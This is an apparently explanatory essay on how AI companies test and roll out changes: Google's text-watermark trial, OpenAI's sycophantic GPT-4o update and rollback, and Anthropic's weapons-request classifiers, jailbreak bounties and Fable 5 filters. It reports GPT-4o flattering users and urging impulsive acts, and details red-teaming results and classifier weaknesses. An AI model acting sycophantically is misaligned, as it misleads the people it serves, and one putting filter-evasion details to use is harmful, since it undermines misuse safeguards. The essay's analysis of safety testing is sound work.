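The n in these formulas counts ratings, and most people don't rate most responses. The article's main text gives the number of responses but not the number of ratings, the width of the intervals or any margin. A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter, assuming ten million responses in each group, a thumbs-up share of 80 percent, an observed difference of +0.01 percentage points, and a margin of half a percentage point.

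| Share of replies rated | Ratings per group | 95 percent interval, in points | Loss of 0.5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | −0.10 to +0.12 | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | −0.34 to +0.36 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | −1.10 to +1.12 | No |

Even in the worst row, a loss of much more than one point is unlikely. The true intervals would be somewhat wider, because the formula treats each rating as independent and one person can leave many. Still, the researchers' conclusion looks sound for any loss an ordinary reader would notice in a single reply.

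The watermark test was poorly suited to detecting effects that build up over several replies. Google assigned individual queries to the two versions, so the same person could get a watermarked reply and then an unwatermarked one. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to single replies, so their ratings couldn't show whether replies had become more alike, which was the one drawback the researchers already knew about.

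Two other measurements support the result. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The answers came from Gemma, a smaller Google model, and raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The researchers published that data, so others can check it, but they can't check the Gemini ratings. Running 30 rounds of the tournament raised Gemma's time per token by 0.57 percent, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

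### Why the ratings say nothing about harm

Google built the watermark to help people recognise machine-written text and so limit its misuse. The live experiment provides no evidence that it does either, because the ratings would have been just as good if a software fault had left every reply unmarked.

The researchers tested detection separately, on text from three smaller public models. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written answers, then counted how many watermarked texts it caught. SynthID-Text did better than the rival methods they tried. But a false-positive rate of 1 percent is high for a teacher who checks every essay in a school where few pupils cheat, because honest essays can make up a large share of those flagged. The researchers also describe letting the detector give no verdict on doubtful texts, which lowers the error rate on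 the rest.

Detecting a watermarked text doesn't prevent anything by itself, either. Somebody has to suspect the text, have access to the detector and act on the result. The text must also come from a company that uses a watermark, and editing weakens the signal. The paper says that watermarks aren't a complete solution. A trial of prevention would have to follow the text after it left Gemini and measure, for instance, whether a platform with the detector removed more machine-written spam than one without it. That would be much harder than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The users in Google's comparison group, at least, gave up no protection of their own during the experiment.

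### How widely companies use it in 2026

The law has since made text watermarks much more common. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form. Anthropic's Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, according to the company's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that carry the watermark worldwide, including through the company's cloud partners, though the watermark may be unreliable on six older models under some settings.

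OpenAI chose its own method, textGrain. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*, OpenAI is introducing it for ChatGPT and Codex only in the European Union, while developers elsewhere can switch it on for some models. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October 2026, describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. Tothemaonline's *Τι αλλάζει με το ChatGPT στην Ευρώπη*, a Greek report on the launch, describes an OpenAI test in which light editing cut the detection rate from about 92 to 66 percent.

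Larger figures have been published for SynthID, but they cover Google's image, video and audio watermarks, which share the name. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google's SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026) put the total at over 100 billion images and videos in May. By October it had passed 180 billion, along with about 240,000 years of audio, according to UNIAN's *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту*. Neither report gives a count for text. The detector that Google opened to the public on 7 October likewise checks images, video and audio. Text detectors remain much less accessible. Anthropic offers its own in a private preview to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and OpenAI is starting with approved researchers and expert organisations.

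Other companies now cite the Gemini experiment as evidence for their own products. After Anthropic announced its watermark, The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* reported that some users worried Claude's answers would get worse. Anthropic responded by citing Google's live test and side-by-side study, along with internal tests for which it gave no figures. The mathematical argument applies to another model that uses the same kind of draw, but the ratings carry over less well because they come from an older Gemini with Google's software and users. Anthropic could easily run the same experiment on Claude, and a published interval from it would be better evidence than Google's results.

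### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI intended the GPT-4o update to improve the model's personality and helpfulness, not to act as a safeguard. But the update went through the same kind of staged testing as a safeguard, and it seems to have weakened an existing restraint.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two post-mortems, explains how the update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more likely to seek a user's approval at the expense of honesty or good advice. In the last phase of training, the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but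 the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the cause.

The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter post-mortem from 29 April, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

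OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No reported obstacle to launch |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
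| Expert testers | Their own impressions from extended use | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |

The company considered holding the update back based on the testers' impressions alone, but gave more weight to the positive response from users and released it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The testers' warning looks prescient in hindsight, but it was vague. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. A company that cancelled a launch whenever an experienced tester felt uneasy would cancel many harmless ones. OpenAI could instead have read a few hundred replies from the A/B test to find out what was making the testers uneasy, which would have delayed the launch by a few days at most.

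OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process included no test for any of them. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress rather than to stop a launch. The A/B test also lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. In its post of 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a person may enjoy being told that a quarrel is entirely someone else's fault, but regret acting on it a month later.

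OpenAI did not publish the size of the A/B test, the margin by which users preferred the update, the number of uneasy testers, or the rate of sycophantic replies before and after the update.

### How approval can rise while behaviour gets worse

Closer study of the ratings might not have helped. Suppose, for example, that 90 percent of conversations are routine and 10 percent concern personal decisions. After an update makes the model more agreeable, the thumbs-up share rises from 80 to 82 percent in routine conversations and from 70 to 80 percent in personal ones, so overall approval rises from 79 to 81.8 percent. But the share of personal conversations in which the model encourages a bad decision also rises, from 5 to 15 percent.

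The harm has tripled, but every approval figure has improved. Breaking the ratings down by topic would make the update look even better, because approval rose most where the harm occurred. Testing more users would only make the company more certain of the improvement. The update would easily pass any non-inferiority test on approval.

OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs ratings, then used thumbs ratings to help judge it. If the training had taught the model to win approval by agreeing with people, the A/B test would have counted this as success. Side-by-side preferences and usage patterns are different measures, but they also reflect what people like in the moment.

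Google also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but they were much less likely to mislead it. Nobody had tuned the watermark to raise ratings, and its design limited how it could alter a reply. Google also only needed to know whether readers would notice any loss of quality, and their opinions are reasonable evidence of that. OpenAI needed to know whether the model gave good advice and told the truth, which the person asking often can't judge.

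### The rollback and the new release rules

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It monitored early usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid introducing new faults.

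OpenAI responded quickly, but it had expanded the release from the first stage to all users in about a day, and the problem took roughly two more days to become clear. If it had paused at 10% of users over the weekend, it might have learned the same thing with far fewer people exposed. Neither post-mortem mentions such a pause or a rollback trigger set in advance.

The programmer Simon Willison had called the post of 29 April "relatively thin". Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, welcomed the longer one and compared it to a good report on a service outage. In it, OpenAI announced six changes to its process:

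- It would approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop one. This would apply even where the evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback.
- It would give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing.
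- It would improve its offline tests and A/B experiments.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to the launch process. The change to launch approval matters most, because OpenAI had made its mistake by letting a good A/B result decide the launch, which the new rule would prevent. But the company didn't say how bad a result would have to be to stop a launch, or who would decide. Volunteers in the alpha phase should find some problems that ratings miss, since they can describe what bothers them, but they may be unlike the users most at risk from a flattering chatbot.

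It is uncertain whether all six rules still apply in late 2026. OpenAI set no date for reviewing them and arranged no outside check. It has continued to measure related behaviour before launches, and its simulated deployments of 2026 include a grader for replies that encourage emotional reliance. However, a company can measure a behaviour without letting the result stop a release, and outsiders would most need to verify the commitment to stop one.

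A stronger A/B test would have been within OpenAI's reach in April 2025. It could have taken random replies from both groups, had graders score them for sycophancy without knowing which model wrote them, and applied the non-inferiority test to that score. Suppose that 5 percent of the old model's replies were sycophantic, and that OpenAI would accept a rise of no more than two percentage points. If the update made no difference, the number of replies needed from each group for an 80 percent chance of showing this is

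n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,900

A few people could have read that many replies in a week, and a language model could have graded them in minutes, though somewhat less reliably. The sample would have been too small to detect rarer behaviour reliably, and single replies wouldn't have shown how a person changes over months of flattery. But grading them would have tested directly for a fault OpenAI already knew was possible.

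## Anthropic's filters against weapons requests: from prototype to standing requirement

Anthropic tests Constitutional Classifiers, its filter against weapons requests, mainly by paying outsiders to break it. User ratings can't be used to judge whether the filter works, because the few people it should stop would rate it badly for stopping them. Anthropic separately measures how often the filter blocks ordinary users. An early prototype refused nearly half of all traffic, while the version Anthropic described in January 2026 flagged about one query in 2,000.

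### Training a filter from written rules

A jailbreak is a way of writing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focus on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. They reason that an untrained person trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

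The researchers build the filter in four steps:

1. They write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the filter should allow and what it should block. The chemical-weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without refusal training writes requests and replies of every kind on the list.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds imitations of known jailbreaks.
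4. The researchers train two classifiers on the results, together with harmless text from contractors.

If a new threat appears, the researchers can edit the rules and generate fresh examples without first collecting real attacks.

The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops. A later, lower estimate can't restart it, so the researchers train the classifier with this in mind. Let σ(z) be the probability that the classifier derives from its raw score z. During training, its prediction after token t is

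(1 − ω) × σ(z at token t) + ω × (highest σ(z) up to token t)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. The first term keeps early learning stable, and the second matches how the filter works in use, where a single high estimate can end the reply.

To choose the thresholds for a later version, the researchers first set limits on wrongful refusals. One limit was a rise of at most half a percentage point on longer WildChat conversations. They then chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The filter could therefore be only as strict as ordinary users would tolerate, although Anthropic accepted a wider blocking margin when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

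### The prototype and its testers

Anthropic prioritized robustness in the prototype, which refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, its chat service. It invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 of them actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they claim only that it exceeded 3,000 hours.

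Each tester tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer qualified if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, though nine contained more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained more than five.

The testers knew the system's design and learned which of their answers had passed, advantages that most attackers lack. But a filter that refused everything would also have stopped them. The trial showed that a very strict filter could stop this group, but not whether a usable one could.

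The researchers traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this fault, because the classifier was working correctly.

The researchers also reran a sample of the testers' prompts with and without each part of the defence. The prompts succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a model with no refusal training and 14 percent against the ordinary Claude. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2 percent, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5 percent. The starting rate was probably low because testers had often reworded the questions so much that even an unguarded model gave no harmful answer. The classifiers' effect is therefore best measured as the drop from 14 to 0.5 percent.

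Willison (2025) was disappointed that the contest set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend their focus on universal jailbreaks by treating a weapons project, in simplified form, as a chain of steps. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they give an attacker a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for every step of a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

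The independence assumption is weak because someone who gets past the filter once can often reuse the same approach, and can look for the missing steps elsewhere. Willison's objection seems right for attackers who already know most of what they need, while the researchers' model fits the complete beginner they had in mind.

### A version that ordinary users could tolerate

For the revised version, the researchers listed many more kinds of harmless content in the rules, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a test on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers estimated that it increased the computing needed by 23.7 percent. The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

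Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the rise in refusals as not statistically significant. This is weak reassurance because a filter placed around a model can add refusals but can't remove any, so the rate can only go up, apart from chance variation in the model's own replies. A rise of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations. If the classifiers caused all 19, sampling error alone puts the true rise between about 0.23 and 0.59 points.

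The drop from 44 percent is also partly due to narrower rules. The prototype covered all four kinds of weapon, whereas the revised version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 percent. Sharma and colleagues also found that refusals rose more noticeably than average among people asking harmless questions about chemistry.

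### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then opened a chemical-weapons version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Anthropic counted 339 participants, all of whom had got past at least the first question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another participant's method was a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

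The public challenge showed that a universal jailbreak existed and that a motivated outsider could find it. The public succeeded in a week where invited experts had failed in two months, but the results are not directly comparable because the two groups faced different classifiers and different questions. An automated grader also told participants in the public challenge whether an answer was detailed enough, which an attacker could otherwise learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could have repaired them or investigated users who kept triggering them.

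Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that the four successful participants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. It describes their answers as consistently much less detailed than those of an unguarded model. The report's scores support this for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the participants scored slightly higher than the unguarded model, 4.8 against 4.4. Participants also moved on as soon as an answer passed, so their scores may understate what they could have obtained.

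### A bounty on an unreleased version

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered testers up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased version of its filters, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This last outside test before launch ran until 18 May, and on 22 May the company moved the testers to its new model, Claude Opus 4.

This bounty and other red-teaming revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote that it had found effective remedies for all of them. It did not publish the number of jailbreaks or say whether every remedy was in place on launch day.

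### Claude Opus 4 and the AI Safety Level 3 standard

With Claude Opus 4, the filter became part of a formal safety standard. Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, tying a model's safeguards to its capabilities. A model reaches one of the policy's thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use weapons of these four kinds. It must then meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which has one part on preventing misuse and another on preventing theft of the model.

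Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the step was provisional. The company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests. A firm answer would take longer, and the company wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults. Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

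Starting early was sensible because the company could switch off an unnecessary filter, although it would refuse some legitimate users until then. Without a filter, a model could help someone build a weapon, and the company could not take back the information.

The misuse part of the standard requires protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, and breaks this down into seven criteria.

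| Criterion | What Anthropic put in place |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Consultations with biosecurity experts |
| Several layers of defence | Refusal training, live classifiers, slower offline monitors |
| Red-teaming | Tests during research, before launch and through the bounty |
| Rapid repair | Retraining the classifiers on variations of a reported attack |
| Monitoring | Offline monitors, bounty reports, searches of forums and black markets |
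| Trusted users | Exemptions after vetting |
| Other companies' platforms | The same classifiers and access rules |

None of these criteria is numerical, and Anthropic argues that the overall risk cannot be credibly quantified. Anthropic wrote the standard itself and interprets it as a duty to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to a weapon. It also judged its own compliance and concluded that it had met the standard.

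Anthropic did publish one estimate that outsiders can assess. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. That much exposure is tolerable only if an attacker needs the model's help for weeks or months, as Anthropic assumes, and would keep losing access during that time. The company acknowledges that it is somewhat uncertain whether a shorter period of help could be enough.

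The evidence from earlier trials also applied only partly to the launched product. The public challenge had concerned chemical weapons, but at launch the classifiers covered only biological ones. They were also smaller than those in the challenge, and Anthropic had set a lower target for false positives, so they might have been easier to beat. The company therefore tested the release candidate against old attacks from the prototype's bounty. It blocked 98.3 percent of them, compared with 93.1 percent for the prototype. It also blocked 99.7 percent of 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. These are good results against known attacks, but 10,000 variations on 25 questions provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate questions would.

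Anthropic also tested how much a successful jailbreak would help. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model and a working jailbreak. The unguarded group did significantly better than the other two, and the jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group. With only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also warns that other jailbreaks may not reduce the model's abilities as much.

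There is better evidence for rapid repair. The researchers divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half and retrained the classifier on them. Attack success on the later half fell from 11 to 0.53 percent. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one or two hours, although deploying a new classifier could take days. The repair also raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thinks more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably fix this. A company that repaired its filter after every reported attack, but checked only the average refusal rate, could make the filter much worse for biologists without noticing.

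### Exemptions for vetted users

Some legitimate work, such as certain biological research, overlaps with what the filter blocks. Loosening the thresholds for everyone would help these users but weaken the protection, so Anthropic instead exempts approved organisations from certain classifier actions. Staff first check by hand that each applicant is legitimate, takes basic security measures and has kept to the usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt organisations' use and can turn the filter back on for them.

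An attacker could exploit the exemptions by deceiving the vetting staff or stealing an approved customer's access key. Anthropic has outside firms search for leaked keys and considers this kind of attack unlikely. Anthropic also offers exemptions to organisations with which it already has a relationship, which favours established customers over students or small laboratories with equally good reasons to ask.

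Anthropic committed to reassessing the safeguards at least once a year. In February 2026, it rewrote its scaling policy around regular risk reports. In one such report, the company still lists the live classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and bounty among its protections for ASL-3 models. It introduced the safeguards as a precaution for one model and now uses them routinely for its stronger models.

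### Two-stage screening

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to make the filter stronger and use less compute. Further red-teaming had shown that the older design was weak because each classifier saw only half of the conversation, and a reply can look harmless when read without the request.

The researchers first replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. Testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often, but the filter needed 50 percent more computing. To reduce the computing needed, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front and sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final version, a probe on Claude's activations replaces the smaller classifier and needs almost no computing to run.

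The final version works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing, averaging over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't set it off.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the reply continues.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The software combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and flags the exchange if the result is too high.

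Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because the user doesn't notice an escalation. Combining the scores also helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on recorded attacks, the pair outperformed two conventional classifiers used together.

Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries, or fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated.

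The reported savings have different baselines. The new system uses about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier, which used the most of any design in the series, and 8 times less than the first two-stage version. It uses 3.5 percent as much as the older pair of classifiers, or about 29 times less. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the system adds roughly 1 percent to the computing for Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is comparable in kind to the earlier figure of 23.7 percent, although both percentages also depend on how much computing the guarded model uses.

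| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Refusals or flags on live traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| First two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final version flags about 14 more queries per 100,000 than the first two-stage version did. Anthropic accepted this increase in return for an eightfold reduction in compute.

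Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the strongest result in the series. The final version had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but the numbers are small. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The case for reading both sides of a conversation is stronger when the results for all three newer designs are combined, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. But the researchers changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions between rounds, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

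### From 0.38 to 0.05 percent

Anthropic's announcement compares the new rate of 0.05 percent with the earlier 0.38 percent and reports a drop of 87 percent. In ten million exchanges, the two rates would produce

10,000,000 × 0.0038 = 38,000 refusals
10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000 refusals

The difference is 33,000 refusals, but several differences in measurement make it unreliable.

The first figure, 0.38, is the rise in refusals over an unguarded Claude, measured on 5,000 conversations. The second, 0.05, is the percentage of all queries that the new filter flagged during a month of live traffic. A conversation can contain many queries, so it is more likely to be flagged than a single query is. If every conversation had five queries and none had more than one flag, flagging 0.05 percent of queries would mean flagging 0.25 percent of conversations, which is much closer to 0.38. The two tests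 also differed in their rules, models and periods.

Another difference is that the filter blocked nothing in shadow mode, so no one reworded a blocked request and set it off again. Anthropic nevertheless calls the result a refusal rate "on harmless queries" during a month of deployment. Cunningham and colleagues counted all flagged queries, some of which may have been harmful. The flag rate was so low that even a few harmful queries could make up a meaningful share of the flags. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the filter caught 90 percent of those, 18 percent of all flags would be correct.

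The paper contains a better baseline, the older pair of classifiers, which refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, or 7,300 in ten million. The new system refuses about 2,300 fewer, a drop of 32 percent. This comparison isn't perfect either, because the researchers describe its refusal rates as coming from the first week of live use, but the new system's 0.05 percent came from shadow mode. Still, it suggests that Anthropic had already made most of the apparent improvement before it built the new system. The large gain from the probe is in cost.

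### Attackers' effort and the missing catch rate

These trials measured false alarms on ordinary traffic, but measured protection only by how hard particular testers found it to break the filter. Red-teaming results depend on who takes part, what they earn and which tools they have. In 2025 Anthropic calculated that its top bounty of $26,000, for about 50 hours of skilled work, came to $520 an hour. That is good pay for a freelance tester, but a hostile group might spend far more. The bounty testers found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty, with considerable effort and automated tools, did find universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage version.

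Measuring the filter's catch rate would require a known set of real attempts. To show with 95 percent confidence that the filter catches at least 95 percent of them, Anthropic would need 59 independent attempts even if the filter missed none, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. Anthropic hasn't published a count of real attempts, and people seriously trying to build such weapons are probably very rare. They are also hard to identify, since a novelist, a student or a paid tester may type the same question. Misses are even harder to find. The offline monitors use more powerful classifiers and may detect some of them later, but an attack that gets past both the live filter and the monitors would go uncounted.

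## Claude Fable 5: starting with strict filters and adjusting them

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that it knew were too strict, and has since loosened the main ones. A staged trial usually starts with a small share of users, but Anthropic applied these filters to everyone from the first day and varied how much they blocked. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gives only to vetted organisations because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The filters have to keep those abilities, and similar ones in biology, from anyone who would misuse them.

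### The safety margin

The filters are classifiers like those Anthropic developed to block weapons requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some probably harmless requests. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so fewer dangerous requests do. Anthropic calls the blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

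A follow-up post by Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that the answer is useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's filters in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better control who has access |
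| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from errors |

The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one.

To see what widening it does, suppose that 100,000 requests concern computer security and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 1.

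| Score | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 800 | 25 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 7,000 | 4 |
| Below 0.2 | 90,000 | 1 |

The company picks a threshold and blocks everything above it.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Extra harmless blocks per extra harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
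| 0.8 | 100 | 40 | |
| 0.6 | 900 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 2,900 | 5 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 9,900 | 1 | 1,750 |

Each step down catches fewer harmful requests and blocks more harmless ones. A step is worth taking if

extra harmful requests caught × cost of a miss > extra harmless requests blocked × cost of a wrongful block

Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 is therefore worthwhile only if a miss does more than 1,750 times as much harm as a wrongful block. That may be true when the miss helps someone with a biological weapon, but hardly when it helps someone deface a website.

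### Fallback to another model

How much a wrongful block hurts the user depends on what they get instead. Anthropic's apps normally send a blocked request to a weaker Opus model, a process Anthropic calls fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app announces the switch, labels the answer with the model that wrote it, and stays on Opus until the user switches back. Blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

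Suppose a refusal does the user one unit of harm, and an answer from a weaker model does a fifth as much. In the example, the last step is then worthwhile if a miss does more than 350 units of harm, instead of 1,750. A company that falls back to a weaker model can therefore justify a wider margin than one that refuses.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compared the options on the same harmless reasoning tasks. The filter lowered Fable 5's score by about 16 percent when nothing replaced the blocked answers. Fable 5 scored 0.92 with fallback to Opus 4.8, compared with 0.74 for Opus 4.8 alone.

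Fallback helps less when the second model also refuses. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark on finding software vulnerabilities, recorded safety refusals in 25 percent of runs with Opus 4.8 and 42 percent with Opus 5. Developers who build Fable 5 into their own software get no fallback unless they set it up. They also pay for requests that the biology filter refuses before any answer begins. Anthropic says this charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

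Long tasks give the filters more chances to trigger. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. But in *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, Fable 5 completed 72.4 percent of trials without handing anything to Opus 4.8. The paper also cites Anthropic's figure for another coding benchmark, in which 20.9 percent of trials involved a fallback.

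### Launch, suspension and return

Anthropic reported in its launch post that participants in an outside bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

Anthropic made its first change the day after launch, to a restriction users couldn't see. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a plan to quietly worsen Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback. The hidden version would have made false positives very hard to count, because users can't report a restriction they don't notice.

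On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Most of what is public about the cause comes from Anthropic. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected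 that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

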